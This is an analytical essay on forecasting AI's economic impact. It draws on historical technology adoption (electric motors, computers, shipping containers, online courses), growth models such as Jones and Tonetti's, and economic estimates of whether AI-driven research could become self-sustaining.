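Some buyers want a person to do the work even if a machine could do it better. Chess programs beat every human player, but spectators still pay to watch people. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how far such preferences could limit world output. Suppose people insist on human work for a quarter of all tasks, AI does the rest without limit, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is one third. Output could still grow eightfold if everyone AI replaced moved into the tasks reserved for humans, but only twofold if nobody moved. They consider 5 to 10 percent of tasks and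 a σ of 0.7 more realistic, which would allow output to grow a thousandfold or more.

They therefore think it very unlikely that these preferences would prevent explosive growth. That seems right for the world economy, although the 5 to 10 percent is a guess, and people may want more human service as they get richer. The preference can still determine the outcome in a particular market, because the share ranges from nearly 100 percent for chess tournaments to nearly zero for tax returns. A forecaster can look for markets where buyers have tried a good machine version and still pay extra for a person. Most patients never meet the radiologist who reads their scan, so a preference for human contact does little to protect that part of the job. It gives more protection to radiologists who perform procedures on frightened patients.

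Status is a different kind of limit on demand, because its value depends on other people not having it. AI tutors might improve every applicant to a famous university, but a university with 2,000 places will still admit 2,000 students. The applicants may learn more, so the forecast depends on whether the outcome being forecast is learning or admission.

Buyers also spend their own time. Suppose a film costs $10 and takes two hours, and the viewer values each hour at $15. The full price, including time, is $40, so making the film free cuts the full price by only a quarter. Even with a demand elasticity of 1.5, people would watch only about 54 percent more films, whereas a 90 percent cut in the full price would raise viewing 32-fold. Limited time may be one reason use of new apps has stayed flat.

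### Adoption as demand by firms

When a firm adopts AI, the software's price may be the smallest part of the cost. Suppose an AI tool would save a company $300,000 a year in staff time, but retraining people and rewriting procedures would cost $1 million. Even if the tool were free, the company would need 3.3 years to recover that money. If its managers require payback within two years, they will wait. A tool that saved $600,000 a year would pay for itself in 1.7 years, so adoption could jump when the tool gets somewhat better. Reorganizing work is also slow. Factories, for example, took decades to make full use of electric motors.

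Three American and international surveys give very different impressions of how far adoption has gone:

- About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Among computing and publishing firms the share is above 60 percent. The figure counts firms, so a bakery with three employees counts as much as a bank with 100,000, and it doesn't show how much each one uses AI.
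- In the third quarter of 2026, 53 percent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16 percent used it daily, as Gallup (2026) found in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*. This measures people's habits but not the time they save, and it can miss AI that runs without an employee.
- Only 37 percent of companies in McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before. The figure covers whether managers see an effect, however small, and doesn't measure its size.

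The first two figures are compatible because large firms employ most people. If one firm with 91 employees uses AI and nine firms with one employee each do not, 10 percent of firms use AI, but 91 percent of employees work at a firm that does. Some employees may also use AI without their managers' knowledge.

AI can bring large benefits that don't show up in profits. If every firm in an industry uses AI to cut its costs by a tenth, competition may force them all to cut prices by as much, so that customers gain but profits stay the same. The flat 37 percent figure is therefore weak evidence that AI isn't useful, though it does count against a forecast that most adopters will soon earn more. Effects can also be much less common than use, as in British radiology, where 75 percent of departments use AI but only about one in five say it has reduced their workload.

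The 16 percent who use AI daily are a better starting point for forecasting output than the 53 percent who have at least tried it. The share of a particular task that AI completes, such as the share of mammograms it reads without a radiologist, would be better still.

### Demand that nobody foresaw

Elasticities describe what people buy now, so they can miss uses that appear only when something becomes cheap or quick. Until the early 2000s, doctors ordered whole-body CT scans only for exceptional trauma cases, but faster scanning and reporting have made them a common choice. Accountants stayed in demand after spreadsheets arrived partly by moving from routine calculation to advice. A forecaster who considered only existing uses would have underestimated demand in either field.

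This objection is strongest for broad outcomes and distant deadlines. New uses take time to spread, so they should matter less to a forecast for next year than to one for 2036. They also help the economy more reliably than they help the industry whose product became cheaper. When food became cheaper, for example, people spent much of the savings on other things, and farm employment kept falling.

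A forecaster can allow for new uses by giving them an explicit probability. Suppose a service is about to become 90 percent cheaper, and its elasticity of demand has been 0.3 in the past. The forecaster might give an 80 percent chance that this elasticity continues and a 20 percent chance that new uses raise it to 1.5. The quantity would most likely double, but the weighted average of the two cases is nearly an eightfold rise. Neither case is close to eightfold, so the forecaster should publish the probabilities instead of the average, such as a 20 percent chance that the quantity grows more than tenfold. The forecaster can then check the 20 percent against past price falls in similar markets.

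## Comparing with earlier technologies

Past price falls can also show whether a cheaper input improved an outcome at all, and how long that took. To use them as a reference class, a forecaster needs a rule for choosing cases, written down before looking at the results. Otherwise a skeptic will pick online courses and an enthusiast will pick the shipping container. One workable rule has three conditions:

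1. Some input became at least five times cheaper within 30 years.
2. Its backers said in advance which outcome it would improve.
3. Somebody measured that outcome for at least ten years afterwards.

The rule includes cases whether or not they succeeded. For each case, the forecaster asks which input became easier to obtain, by how much, and whether a shortage of that input was limiting the outcome. The last answer should rest on evidence from before the result, because in hindsight anyone can name a limit that explains a failure.

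### Electric motors

American factories began using electric motors in about 1883. According to Power Magazine, real electricity prices fell by an average of 6 percent a year between 1890 and 1920, or 84 percent in total. But *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) puts energy at only 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs, using figures that engineers published at the time. A forecaster in 1900 could have concluded that free electricity would cut those costs by 3 percent at most.

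The larger gain came from rearranging the factory. A steam engine turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts connected the shaft to the machines, so the machines had to stand in rows along it. Early adopters often replaced the engine with one large electric motor and kept the shaft. Once each machine had its own motor, owners could arrange the machines in the order of the work, so materials no longer traveled back and forth.

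The economic historian Paul David used the history of factory electrification to explain why its benefits came so late. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of factories' mechanical power in 1899 and 78 percent in 1929. Owners had waited because their old plants still worked, and many got the full benefit only when they built new ones in the 1920s.

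Higher labor costs, as well as electricity, gave firms a reason to reorganize. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Damron (2025), in *Gains from Factory Electrification*, cites estimates that electrification accounts for a quarter to a half of the decade's productivity growth in manufacturing.

Damron also followed 714 cotton mills in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926. Output per worker rose about 10 percent in mills that electrified, relative to mills that did not. Fully electrified mills did better than partly electrified ones. This supports David's account, although well-run mills may have been more likely to convert completely.

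Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020), in *Powering Up Productivity*, dispute the idea that factories were slow to adapt. They compared industries that needed a lot of power with those that needed little, in counties near hydroelectric plants and far from them. Near the plants, productivity gains appeared by 1900, and factories changed their equipment and workforce within ten years. This evidence suggests that the national delay came mainly from a lack of cheap electricity.

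Both accounts are probably partly right. By 1920, being near hydropower had raised productivity about 10 percent more in an industry that used a lot of power than in one that used little. Overall manufacturing productivity then rose 76 percent in a decade. Cheap power seems to have brought a modest gain quickly, while new layouts and the changes in the labor market together brought a larger one later.

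Either way, a ceiling of 3 percent was far too low, because it included only the task that electricity did more cheaply. The forecaster should also have counted tasks that electricity could make unnecessary, such as carrying materials around the factory, which accounted for more than 20 percent of the average factory's wage bill.

### Computers

Computers are the closest precedent for AI because they also made some mental work very cheap. The fall in their share of income, mentioned earlier, also appears in data from Jones (2025), *AI and Economic Growth*, where computers' share of American GDP rose from about 2.5 to 3.1 percent in the 1990s and then fell to 2 percent. The level is lower than in the series that Jones and Tonetti use, but both series fell by roughly a third from their peak.

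The fall is smaller than it would have been if computers had kept doing the same tasks. If computing became 95 percent cheaper relative to everything else, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3 and no new uses, its share would fall by 88 percent, since 0.05^0.7 is about 0.12. Unless σ is close to 1, new uses must have made up most of the difference. Looking at automation in general, Jones and Tonetti similarly find that American private business would have lost 87 percent of its productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 if machines had improved as they did but had never taken on tasks beyond those automated by 1950.

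American income per person has grown at about 2 percent a year for 150 years, with no lasting change when computers arrived. Labor productivity growth rose from about 1.5 percent a year to nearly 3 percent between 1995 and 2004, but then fell back. Jones suggests that great inventions may have kept growth from slowing, in which case computers contributed a lot even though the trend did not change. Steady growth is therefore good evidence against an explosion in growth, but weak evidence about how much computers added to it.

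### Drug candidates and genomes

In the 1980s and 1990s, combinatorial chemistry, a way of making large families of related molecules at once, let each chemist produce perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $100 million in 2001 to under $1,000 two decades later. Drug companies expected both advances to lead to more medicines.

In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues calculated that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. The decline began long before either technology, so neither caused it, and it might have been steeper without them. But they did not reverse it for many years. The scarce input was knowledge of which molecules would work in patients, and having more candidates added little to that knowledge. David Newman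 and Gordon Cragg reviewed the medicines approved between 1981 and mid-2006 and found only one, the cancer drug sorafenib, that had originated in combinatorial chemistry.

Sequencing may yet prove a success. The decline in drugs per dollar stopped around 2010, and drugs whose targets have support from human genetics are more than twice as likely to succeed in trials. This makes sense because genetic data can help predict what will work in people in a way that having more molecules to test can't.

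### Online courses

In 2012 several companies and universities began offering free online courses to anyone. Sebastian Thrun, who founded one of the companies, predicted that in 50 years only ten institutions in the world would provide higher education.

Lectures were already close to free. Libraries lent textbooks, Britain's Open University had broadcast lectures since 1971, and MIT had posted course materials online for a decade. If a shortage of lectures had been keeping people from an education, these sources should have had a much larger effect. Students also needed time, motivation and a qualification that employers recognized.

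Justin Reich and José Ruipérez-Valiente reported in 2019 that only about 3 percent of people who registered for Harvard's and MIT's online courses in 2017–18 finished them. About half of registrants never opened the course, so the completion rate among those who started was higher. Among students who paid for a certificate, 46 percent finished, though people who pay are more committed to begin with.

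The effect again depends on which outcome is measured. Three percent of millions of registrations is a lot of people, so the courses increased the number who complete some university-level study, but they did not replace degrees. Georgia Tech came closer with an online master's in computer science that costs about $7,000 and leads to its ordinary diploma. The program has enrolled more than 10,000 students at a time.

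### Shipping containers

Before containers, dockworkers loaded ships one crate, sack or barrel at a time. In his history of the container, Marc Levinson describes a 1954 voyage from Brooklyn to Germany on which cargo handling at the two ports made up 37 percent of the total cost and the sea crossing only 11.5 percent. A forecaster with those figures would have identified cargo handling as a likely constraint and calculated that making it free could cut the total cost by at most 37 percent.

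In 1956 the trucking entrepreneur Malcom McLean sent 58 containers by ship from Newark to Houston. Loading his ship cost about 16 cents a ton, compared with $5.83 for loose cargo that year, but containers took more than a decade to spread. Companies used boxes of different sizes until they agreed on standards in the late 1960s. Ports had to buy cranes and clear land, and dock unions negotiated compensation for lost work. Between 1965 and 1970, the amount of cargo dockworkers moved per hour rose from 1.7 tons to 30.

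Daniel Bernhofen and colleagues estimate that containers raised trade between industrial countries by 320 percent within five years of adoption. That is probably too high, since governments were also cutting tariffs and countries may have adopted containers because they expected more trade. But even a quarter of that effect would be large. The price of ocean freight fell surprisingly little, partly because oil became so expensive in the 1970s. Much of the benefit came from faster and more reliable delivery, which a forecast of freight rates would have missed.

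| Technology | Promise | What got cheap | Actual limit | Result | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors | Cheaper factory power | Electricity, by 84% in 30 years | Factory layout, old plants, access to cheap power | Productivity growth above 5% a year in the 1920s | About 35 years |
| Computers | More productive businesses | Computing, by a factor of millions | Tasks that computers could not do | Growth near 2%, with a surge from 1995 to 2004 | About 40 years to the surge |
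| Combinatorial chemistry and gene sequencing | More new drugs | Molecules and genomes | Knowing what works in patients | Drugs per dollar fell until about 2010 | About 20 years, if sequencing explains the recovery |
| Online courses | University education for all | Lectures | Time, motivation, recognized degrees | About 3% of registrants finish | No transformation after 14 years |
| Shipping containers | Cheaper, faster freight | Loading, by 97% | Cargo handling | Much more trade | 10 to 15 years |

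### The productivity J-curve

A technology that will eventually raise productivity can look for years just like one that never will. In 2021, Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described one reason, the productivity J-curve. Firms that adopt a broadly useful technology have to redesign work and retrain staff. Accountants treat that spending as a running cost rather than an investment, so measured productivity dips before it rises.

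Suppose 100 workers make 100 units a day. For two years, ten of them redesign the process while the other 90 make 90 units, so measured productivity falls by 10 percent. In the third year all 100 return to production and make 120 units. If statisticians had counted the redesign as output, measured productivity would not have fallen.

These hidden investments can be large. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) cites Brynjolfsson and his colleagues' estimate that counting them would put 2017 American productivity 15.9 percent above the official figure. They inferred the investments partly from firms' stock market values, so an overvalued market would inflate the estimate.

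The J-curve is also a convenient excuse, because it can explain any bad result. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) argues that software development with AI is now at the bottom of the curve, since firms have the tools but lack good specifications and methods of verification. That is plausible, but the claim can't fail unless somebody says when the gains should appear. Several checks can separate a J-curve from a disappointment:

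- Firms should be spending heavily on reorganization. Valued at cost, a J-curve can hide a gain no larger than that spending. To hide a 10 percent gain across the American economy, firms would have to spend about $3 trillion a year on it, which is more than they spend on equipment of every kind. A hidden gain of 1 or 2 percent is much easier to believe.
- Firms that started early should be pulling ahead of firms that started recently.
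- New firms, which have nothing to rebuild, should gain almost at once. New factories designed around electric motors did. Companies founded on combinatorial chemistry had no old laboratories to convert, and most still found few drugs.

The early evidence on AI fits a J-curve but does not establish one. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* cites Census Bureau data in which most firms that adopted industrial AI had disruptions at first and improvements later. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found that large American companies in the early stages of adoption were 1 to 3 percent less profitable than non-adopters, while those that used AI deeply were about 6 percent more profitable. However, profitable companies can better afford deep adoption, and the paper found no significant link between adoption and revenue per employee.

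### How far to trust the comparison

These five cases fit the rule, but they don't show how often cheap inputs transform outcomes, because they are famous examples from a list that would run to dozens. People remember online courses because of the grand promises made for them, while successes such as synthetic fertilizer and barcodes have become so ordinary that they are overlooked. Even if the five were a random sample, with motors and containers as the two successes, a forecaster who started with no opinion about the success rate could say with 90 percent confidence only that it lies between 15 and 73 percent.

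The count also depends on when it is made. Robotaxis looked like a failure in 2018 and now look like a late success, while nuclear power and supersonic flight still fall well short of what was promised. A case is better recorded as "not yet, after 14 years" than as a failure.

Confident dismissals of new technologies have often been wrong too. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Skeptics repeated the line for years, until productivity growth nearly doubled. In 1998 Paul Krugman predicted that the internet would matter no more to the economy than the fax machine. New York City kept rebuilding piers for loose cargo while the container trade moved across the harbor to New Jersey. Anyone who collects failed promises about technology should also collect failed dismissals, selecting both by the same rule.

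David and Wright themselves warned against using the history of electric motors to predict the future. They noted that computers in the late 1980s had spread about as far as motors had by 1900. They thought this was a good reason for patience, but did not think it showed that a productivity surge must follow or when one would come. The surge under way as they wrote lasted about a decade and was smaller than the one in the 1920s.

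The comparison is most useful for estimating delays and finding mistakes in a forecast. Cost shares provided a sensible first estimate for containers but a bad one for electric motors, so a low ceiling is worth rechecking whenever a technology might change the layout of the work.

### Whether AI can do the adapting

AI might avoid the long delays of earlier technologies because it can do much of the work of adapting. Each new use of a computer required somebody to understand the task and write a program, so computers took on new tasks only as quickly as people could do this work. Jones and Tonetti estimate that most of the growth came from machines taking on new tasks. AI can write the program, redesign the procedure and train the staff, and it is available in any office with an internet connection. If Fiszbein and colleagues are right that factories adapted quickly wherever power was cheap,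 then much of electricity's delay came from waiting for cheap power, and AI has no equivalent delay. Even Jones, who expects bottlenecks to slow things down, thinks AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

However, a lack of money or nearby power often held firms back, and better thinking would not have supplied either. Damron found that factories running on water power were less likely to electrify than those running on steam, probably because their owners had already paid for the waterworks. Corporations electrified more often than individual owners, mostly because they had more capital. Factories within 30 kilometers of a hydroelectric plant were also more likely to convert. AI is also not the first technology to help with invention. Jones, quoted on the blog Conversable Economist, points out that many earlier technologies automated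 parts of research, yet growth stayed at 2 percent.

The argument for a shorter delay is stronger for firms that mainly have to replace software and habits, such as accounting firms, than for a steelmaker whose furnaces will last another 20 years. Adoption so far fits this. According to *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, 5.7 percent of these companies used AI deeply in 2025, up from 1 percent in 2022, and two thirds of those deep users were technology companies. But technology companies also sell AI, so they had other reasons to adopt it first.

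A forecaster can apply Amdahl's law to the delay. Suppose similar reorganizations used to take twelve years: five to redesign the work, write software and train people, then four for old equipment to wear out, then three to win over those who stood to lose. If AI cuts the first five years to one, the delay falls to eight. A firm with no equipment to replace would need four years instead of eight. A new firm, with no old equipment and no staff to win over, might need only one. The shortest delays should therefore come in industries that new firms can easily enter, and if AI differs from earlier technologies, the evidence should appear there first.

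## What growth models say about the whole economy

In any one year, GDP grows at about the average rate of its sectors, weighted by their shares of spending. A sector with 10 percent of spending that grows by 20 percent adds about two percentage points to GDP growth. A shortage of electricians or a delay at a steelmaker therefore slows total growth in proportion to how much people spend on the affected product. Over a decade, this calculation becomes inaccurate because the shares change.

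In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones model an economy in which machines gradually take over tasks. As long as some essential tasks remain hard to improve, they limit long-run growth, however good the machines become at the rest. But if AI does all the work, including the research that produces new ideas, growth can explode.

Suppose AI makes the output of some tasks grow by 20 percent a year, while the output of all other tasks grows by 1 percent a year and the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.5.

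| Year | Fast tasks' share of spending | Growth of the economy over the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 6.0% |
| 10 | 7% | 2.1% |
| 20 | 1% | 1.2% |

Growth falls by four fifths even though the machines keep improving as quickly as ever, a result known as the Baumol effect. If enough slow tasks moved into the fast group each year to keep its share at 30 percent, the economy would keep growing at about 6 percent. A long-range growth forecast therefore depends heavily on how quickly machines take on new tasks, as well as on how quickly they improve at the old ones.

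### How Jones and Tonetti's model works

The ceilings that Jones and Tonetti calculated for free software and free office work were only a preliminary to their main model, which follows the economy over time. In the version of March 2026, it works like this:

1. All production takes many tasks, with σ at 0.3. For each task, a firm uses either a machine or a person, whichever costs less.
2. Machines improve faster than people. When a machine becomes as cheap as a person at some task, the firm automates it. The switch itself adds nothing to output, because the two costs are equal at that moment. The gain comes later, as the machine goes on improving.
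3. Better machines come from ideas, and ideas come from research, which receives a fixed share of output. Ideas get harder to find. Each time the stock of ideas doubles, research spending has to rise eightfold to keep the stock growing at the same rate.
4. Better machines lead firms to automate more tasks. This raises output, which pays for more research.

In the historical half of the paper, productivity growth (growth in output beyond what extra capital and labor explain) has two parts:

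productivity growth = basic growth + machines' share of income × machines' advantage.

The advantage is how much faster machines improve than people. For American private business from 1950 to 2023, basic growth was −0.1 percent a year, machines' share of income was 35 percent, and their advantage was 3.6 percentage points a year. Productivity growth was therefore −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.2 percent a year, and nearly all of it came from machines improving faster than people.

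The weak point is how Jones and Tonetti measured automation. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each sector and judge what fraction machines did in each decade. It estimated that machines did 33 percent of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, so firms automated about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. If the true rate were half that, the lowest advantage consistent with the data would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1. The results have also changed between versions. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk the two economists gave in February, puts automation's contribution to past growth at around half, while the March paper puts it at 87 percent.

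### Two futures from one model

Jones and Tonetti run the model forward twice. In the slow case, machines keep the advantage they have had across private business. In the fast case, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

| | Slow case | Fast case |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' advantage over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth of income per person in 2020 | 2.0% | 4.2% |
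| Growth later | 2.5% in 2075 | Just under 10% in 2040 |
| Income in 2060 | 13% above the old trend | Infinite, if machines can do every task |
| Strength of the loop (Φ) | 0.95 | 2.06 |

Infinite income is impossible, so it only marks the point where the model stops being useful. In newer simulations that Charles Jones showed in May 2026, growth is slightly faster in the slow case and noticeably faster in the fast case, at 13 percent by 2040.

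Almost all of the difference between the slow and fast cases comes from one number, the effect of ideas on machines. An increase of 1 percent in ideas makes machines about 4 percent better in the slow case and 10 percent better in the fast case. Both cases use the same σ, the same rate at which ideas get harder to find, and the same improvement in people of half a percent a year.

Φ measures how strongly growth feeds on itself. A 1 percent rise in total output pays for ideas that eventually raise output per person by Φ percent. When Φ is below 1, each round of this feedback is smaller than the last and growth settles at a steady rate, but when Φ is above 1, each round is larger and growth explodes.

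The slow case is close to that threshold. Its steady rate is 19 percent a year, although the economy takes a very long time to approach it. With Φ at 0.90 instead of 0.95, the steady rate would be 9 percent. The slow case becomes explosive once σ exceeds about 0.32, by the paper's approximation, and several newer estimates of σ are higher.

But crossing the threshold changes little for a long time. A rough formula in the paper gives the years until an explosion as 1/((Φ − 1) × g), where g is the initial growth rate. With σ at 0.4, Φ would be about 1.1, and an economy growing at 2 percent a year would take around 450 years to explode. A forecast for 2040 or 2060 depends far more on how quickly machines improve than on whether growth is explosive in theory.

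Jones and Tonetti compare three versions of their model: machines eventually do every task, people always keep 3 percent of tasks, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. In the slow case, the three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. In the fast case, they separate by the 2050s. If people keep 3 percent of tasks, income never becomes infinite, and growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve.

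The dates in the fast case need adjusting. The simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent, but actual American growth per person since 2019 has been closer to 2 percent. A forecaster who expects machines to start improving at the faster rate in 2027 should add about seven years to the dates, which puts 10 percent growth in the late 2040s.

### Why the estimates differ so much

Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) gives the best-known low estimate. He multiplies the share of GDP in tasks that AI will profitably take over within ten years, roughly 5 percent, by the average cost saving on those tasks, roughly 14 percent. The product is a gain of 0.7 percent over the decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year.

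Aghion and Simon Bunel, in *AI and Growth* (2024), questioned some of Acemoglu's inputs and estimated a gain of about 0.7 percentage points a year, ten times his estimate. If AI cut costs by as much as Acemoglu assumed, it would have to take over tasks worth half of GDP to produce a gain that large.

At the other extreme, Erdil and Besiroglu think growth above 30 percent a year is plausible. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2020), by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, surveys models with similar results. The argument for explosive growth is that an economy can build more machines but not more people, so if AI and robots can do any job, savings can buy workers as well as machines. Doubling both then doubles output, and the larger economy also pays for more research, so output more than doubles. As this repeats, growth accelerates.

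| Source | Growth effect | Share of work that AI or other machines take over |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Under 0.1 points a year for a decade | About 5% of GDP within ten years |
| Aghion and Bunel | About 0.7 points a year for a decade | Up to half of GDP, if savings per task are as Acemoglu assumes |
| Jones and Tonetti, slow case | 0.5 points by 2075 | About 2% of the remaining human tasks a year at first |
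| Jones and Tonetti, fast case | About 8 points by 2040 | About 4% of the remaining human tasks a year at first |
| Erdil and Besiroglu; Trammell and Korinek | 30% a year or more possible | Nearly all |

These forecasts differ mainly in the share of human work that AI takes over by a given date. σ, which measures how well machines can substitute for people, determines how much the remaining human work holds growth back, but it stops mattering if almost no human work remains. Acemoglu's 5 percent is probably too low, because he based it on studies of the first chatbots, and current models can do far more. His method is sound for small changes over short periods, but it can't describe explosive growth because it doesn't include feedback from output to research.

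A low σ also doesn't guarantee that people will keep part of the work. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models machines that learn from data. In its model, the economy approaches full automation even when tasks are complements, because machines improve at the next task in line as quickly as at the tasks they already do. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a similar result by Tom Davidson and colleagues, in which growth can become infinite despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

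GDP is also only one of the outcomes AI could affect. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) accepts Charles Jones's view of growth but suggests that AI research might give people several more decades of healthy life. GDP would record little of that benefit.

### Objections to the model

Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that the model contains nothing specific to AI and would have looked familiar to a growth economist ten years ago. He was responding to an earlier version, in which output was only 4 percent higher by 2040, but most of his points also apply to the March version.

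One objection is that firms aim their research at bottlenecks. In the model, a new idea improves machines by the same percentage at every task, but a real company short of electricians has a strong reason to develop a robot that can wire a house. Jones and Tonetti partly answer this by pointing out that firms had the same incentive in the past, so the historical data already reflect whatever they achieved. The objection therefore holds only if AI helps firms aim better than before. That is plausible for software and chemistry, where AI can try many approaches cheaply, but less so for nursing.

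Coey also proposes adding digital workers, a stock of AI labor that grows with investment in AI. The model can partly represent them already, because it treats anything that replaces a person at a task as a machine. But it has no separate stock that could grow much faster than buildings and vehicles. Digital workers might also take over many tasks at once, whereas in the model, automation proceeds one task at a time.

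AI might also make research more productive by helping scientists find and combine earlier work. If, as a result, each doubling of ideas required four times the research spending instead of eight, and everything else stayed the same, Φ in the slow case would rise from 0.95 to 1.43. Growth would eventually explode, but by the rough formula above this would take more than a century.

Coey's most serious objection for near-term forecasts is that people and AI often do a task together. In the model, either a machine or a person does each task, so better machines never make people better at the tasks they still do. Suppose an AI assistant let electricians, nurses and managers improve by 2 percent a year instead of 0.5. People receive 65 percent of income, so growth would immediately rise by 0.65 × 1.5, or about one percentage point. That is twice the acceleration that the slow case produces by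 2075.

The blogger Bayesian Investor disagrees with Jones about robots. He expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, because he thinks robots will do general physical work as well as a typical person by about 2030. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people will probably do for several more decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night or rewiring a renovated building. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires. He also points out that the historical data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI that can learn many kinds of task.

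The model can accommodate this view, because it produces explosive growth if machines can do everything by 2030. Bayesian Investor himself says that his assumptions should give his forecast. The dispute is therefore about when capable robots will arrive and how quickly factories can build them. In the earlier robot example, replacing all American hands-on workers would take seven years even if the number of robots doubled every year. For growth to reach 30 percent by 2040, capable robots would have to arrive by about 2030 and their number would have to double roughly every year.

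Bayesian Investor goes too far in claiming that σ stops mattering once human labor is no longer the bottleneck. He expects energy to be among the limits after 2030, and how far an economy can grow with plenty of robots and too little energy still depends on how easily one can replace the other. That elasticity may be very different from the σ between human tasks.

### AI research as the exception

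AI research could be an exception because it produces better AI, which can then do more of the research, a process known as recursive self-improvement. This process needs computing power but no new roads or houses, so AI research and the economy could accelerate at very different times.

Tadepalli asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of researchers and computers. In his model this requires rapid progress in two things:

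- Capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. If only this improves, the same computers have to do more kinds of work, so AI gets through less of each.
- Efficiency, the amount of work AI does per unit of computing. If only this improves, AI does its own tasks in abundance while researchers can't keep up with theirs.

He divides the growth rate of each kind of progress by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. A ratio above 1 means that progress more than offsets the growing difficulty of further research. For efficiency, the computing needed for the same work has fallen about 2.5-fold a year, while the staff of leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of the two growth rates is 1.07, barely above the threshold.

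Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks that records which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. METR times skilled people on tasks and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling lets AI do 60 percent of the remaining human work. His ratio for capability is 3.45, excluding progress due to more computing.

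Tadepalli then repeats the calculation 200,000 times with inputs drawn from the range of published estimates. Both ratios exceed 1 in 49 percent of these draws, and efficiency has the lower ratio in 80 percent. He warns that 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are so uncertain. Estimates of how fast efficiency improves, for example, differ more than tenfold.

Tadepalli's figure for capability looks too high. The doubling time and the 60 percent together imply that each year AI becomes able to do about 92 percent of the remaining human research work. Jones and Tonetti's rate for the computer industry, the fastest they measured, is about 4 percent. METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, which much of a researcher's work lacks. If capability progress were less than 29 percent of Tadepalli's estimate, it would be too slow to sustain an acceleration.

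### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, look for the point at which the loop could sustain itself. They multiply three quantities:

return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability.

If the product is above 1, AI progress accelerates without any more people or computers. The return to research is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research inputs. Both have roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1. The last quantity, which measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (a score that combines many benchmarks), is estimated at 6.5. For progress to accelerate, each extra point a model scores on the index must therefore make AI research more productive by over 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

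Cunningham and colleagues use reports of how much AI speeds up engineers to estimate that the actual figure has been around 9 percent since coding agents appeared. That makes the product about 0.6, so the loop doesn't yet sustain itself, but they think the figure has been rising.

Their conclusion depends on the same uncertain number as Tadepalli's. The next table keeps research inputs growing threefold a year but uses other efficiency estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list.

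| Efficiency improves each year by a factor of | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10 | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the current 9 percent would already be enough. However, research inputs may be growing faster than threefold, which would mean a lower return to research and a higher threshold. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The laboratories could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how much computing their recent models needed and what they spend on staff, experiments and AI agents.

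### Computing or judgment

Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing that researchers use for experiments, which may be the tightest limit. In 2024 OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research computing for experiments and other work that didn't go directly into a released model, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of developing a model, according to another estimate. If free AI labor replaced those researchers and the savings were spent on more computing, the earlier ceiling formula gives a maximum speedup of 1.8 times with σ at 0.3 and 2.25 times with σ at 0.5. AI could raise that ceiling by designing smaller experiments that are as informative as large ones.

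The historical data can't show how easily researchers and computing replace each other, since Whitfill and Wu found either no ceiling or a very hard one. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an inexpensive survey asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing, and both. If doubling the researchers would achieve little but doubling both would achieve a lot, computing is the binding constraint.

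Judgment, the ability to choose a promising idea and recognize when an experiment has failed, could also be the limit. The evidence that Cunningham and colleagues cite is mixed. In one study, AI-generated ideas for AI research were rated highly compared with people's ideas. Another found that models had weaknesses in choosing ideas and carrying them out. AI companies' own reports show that models generally do better on optimization problems than people given 8 to 40 hours, but solve few complex debugging problems.

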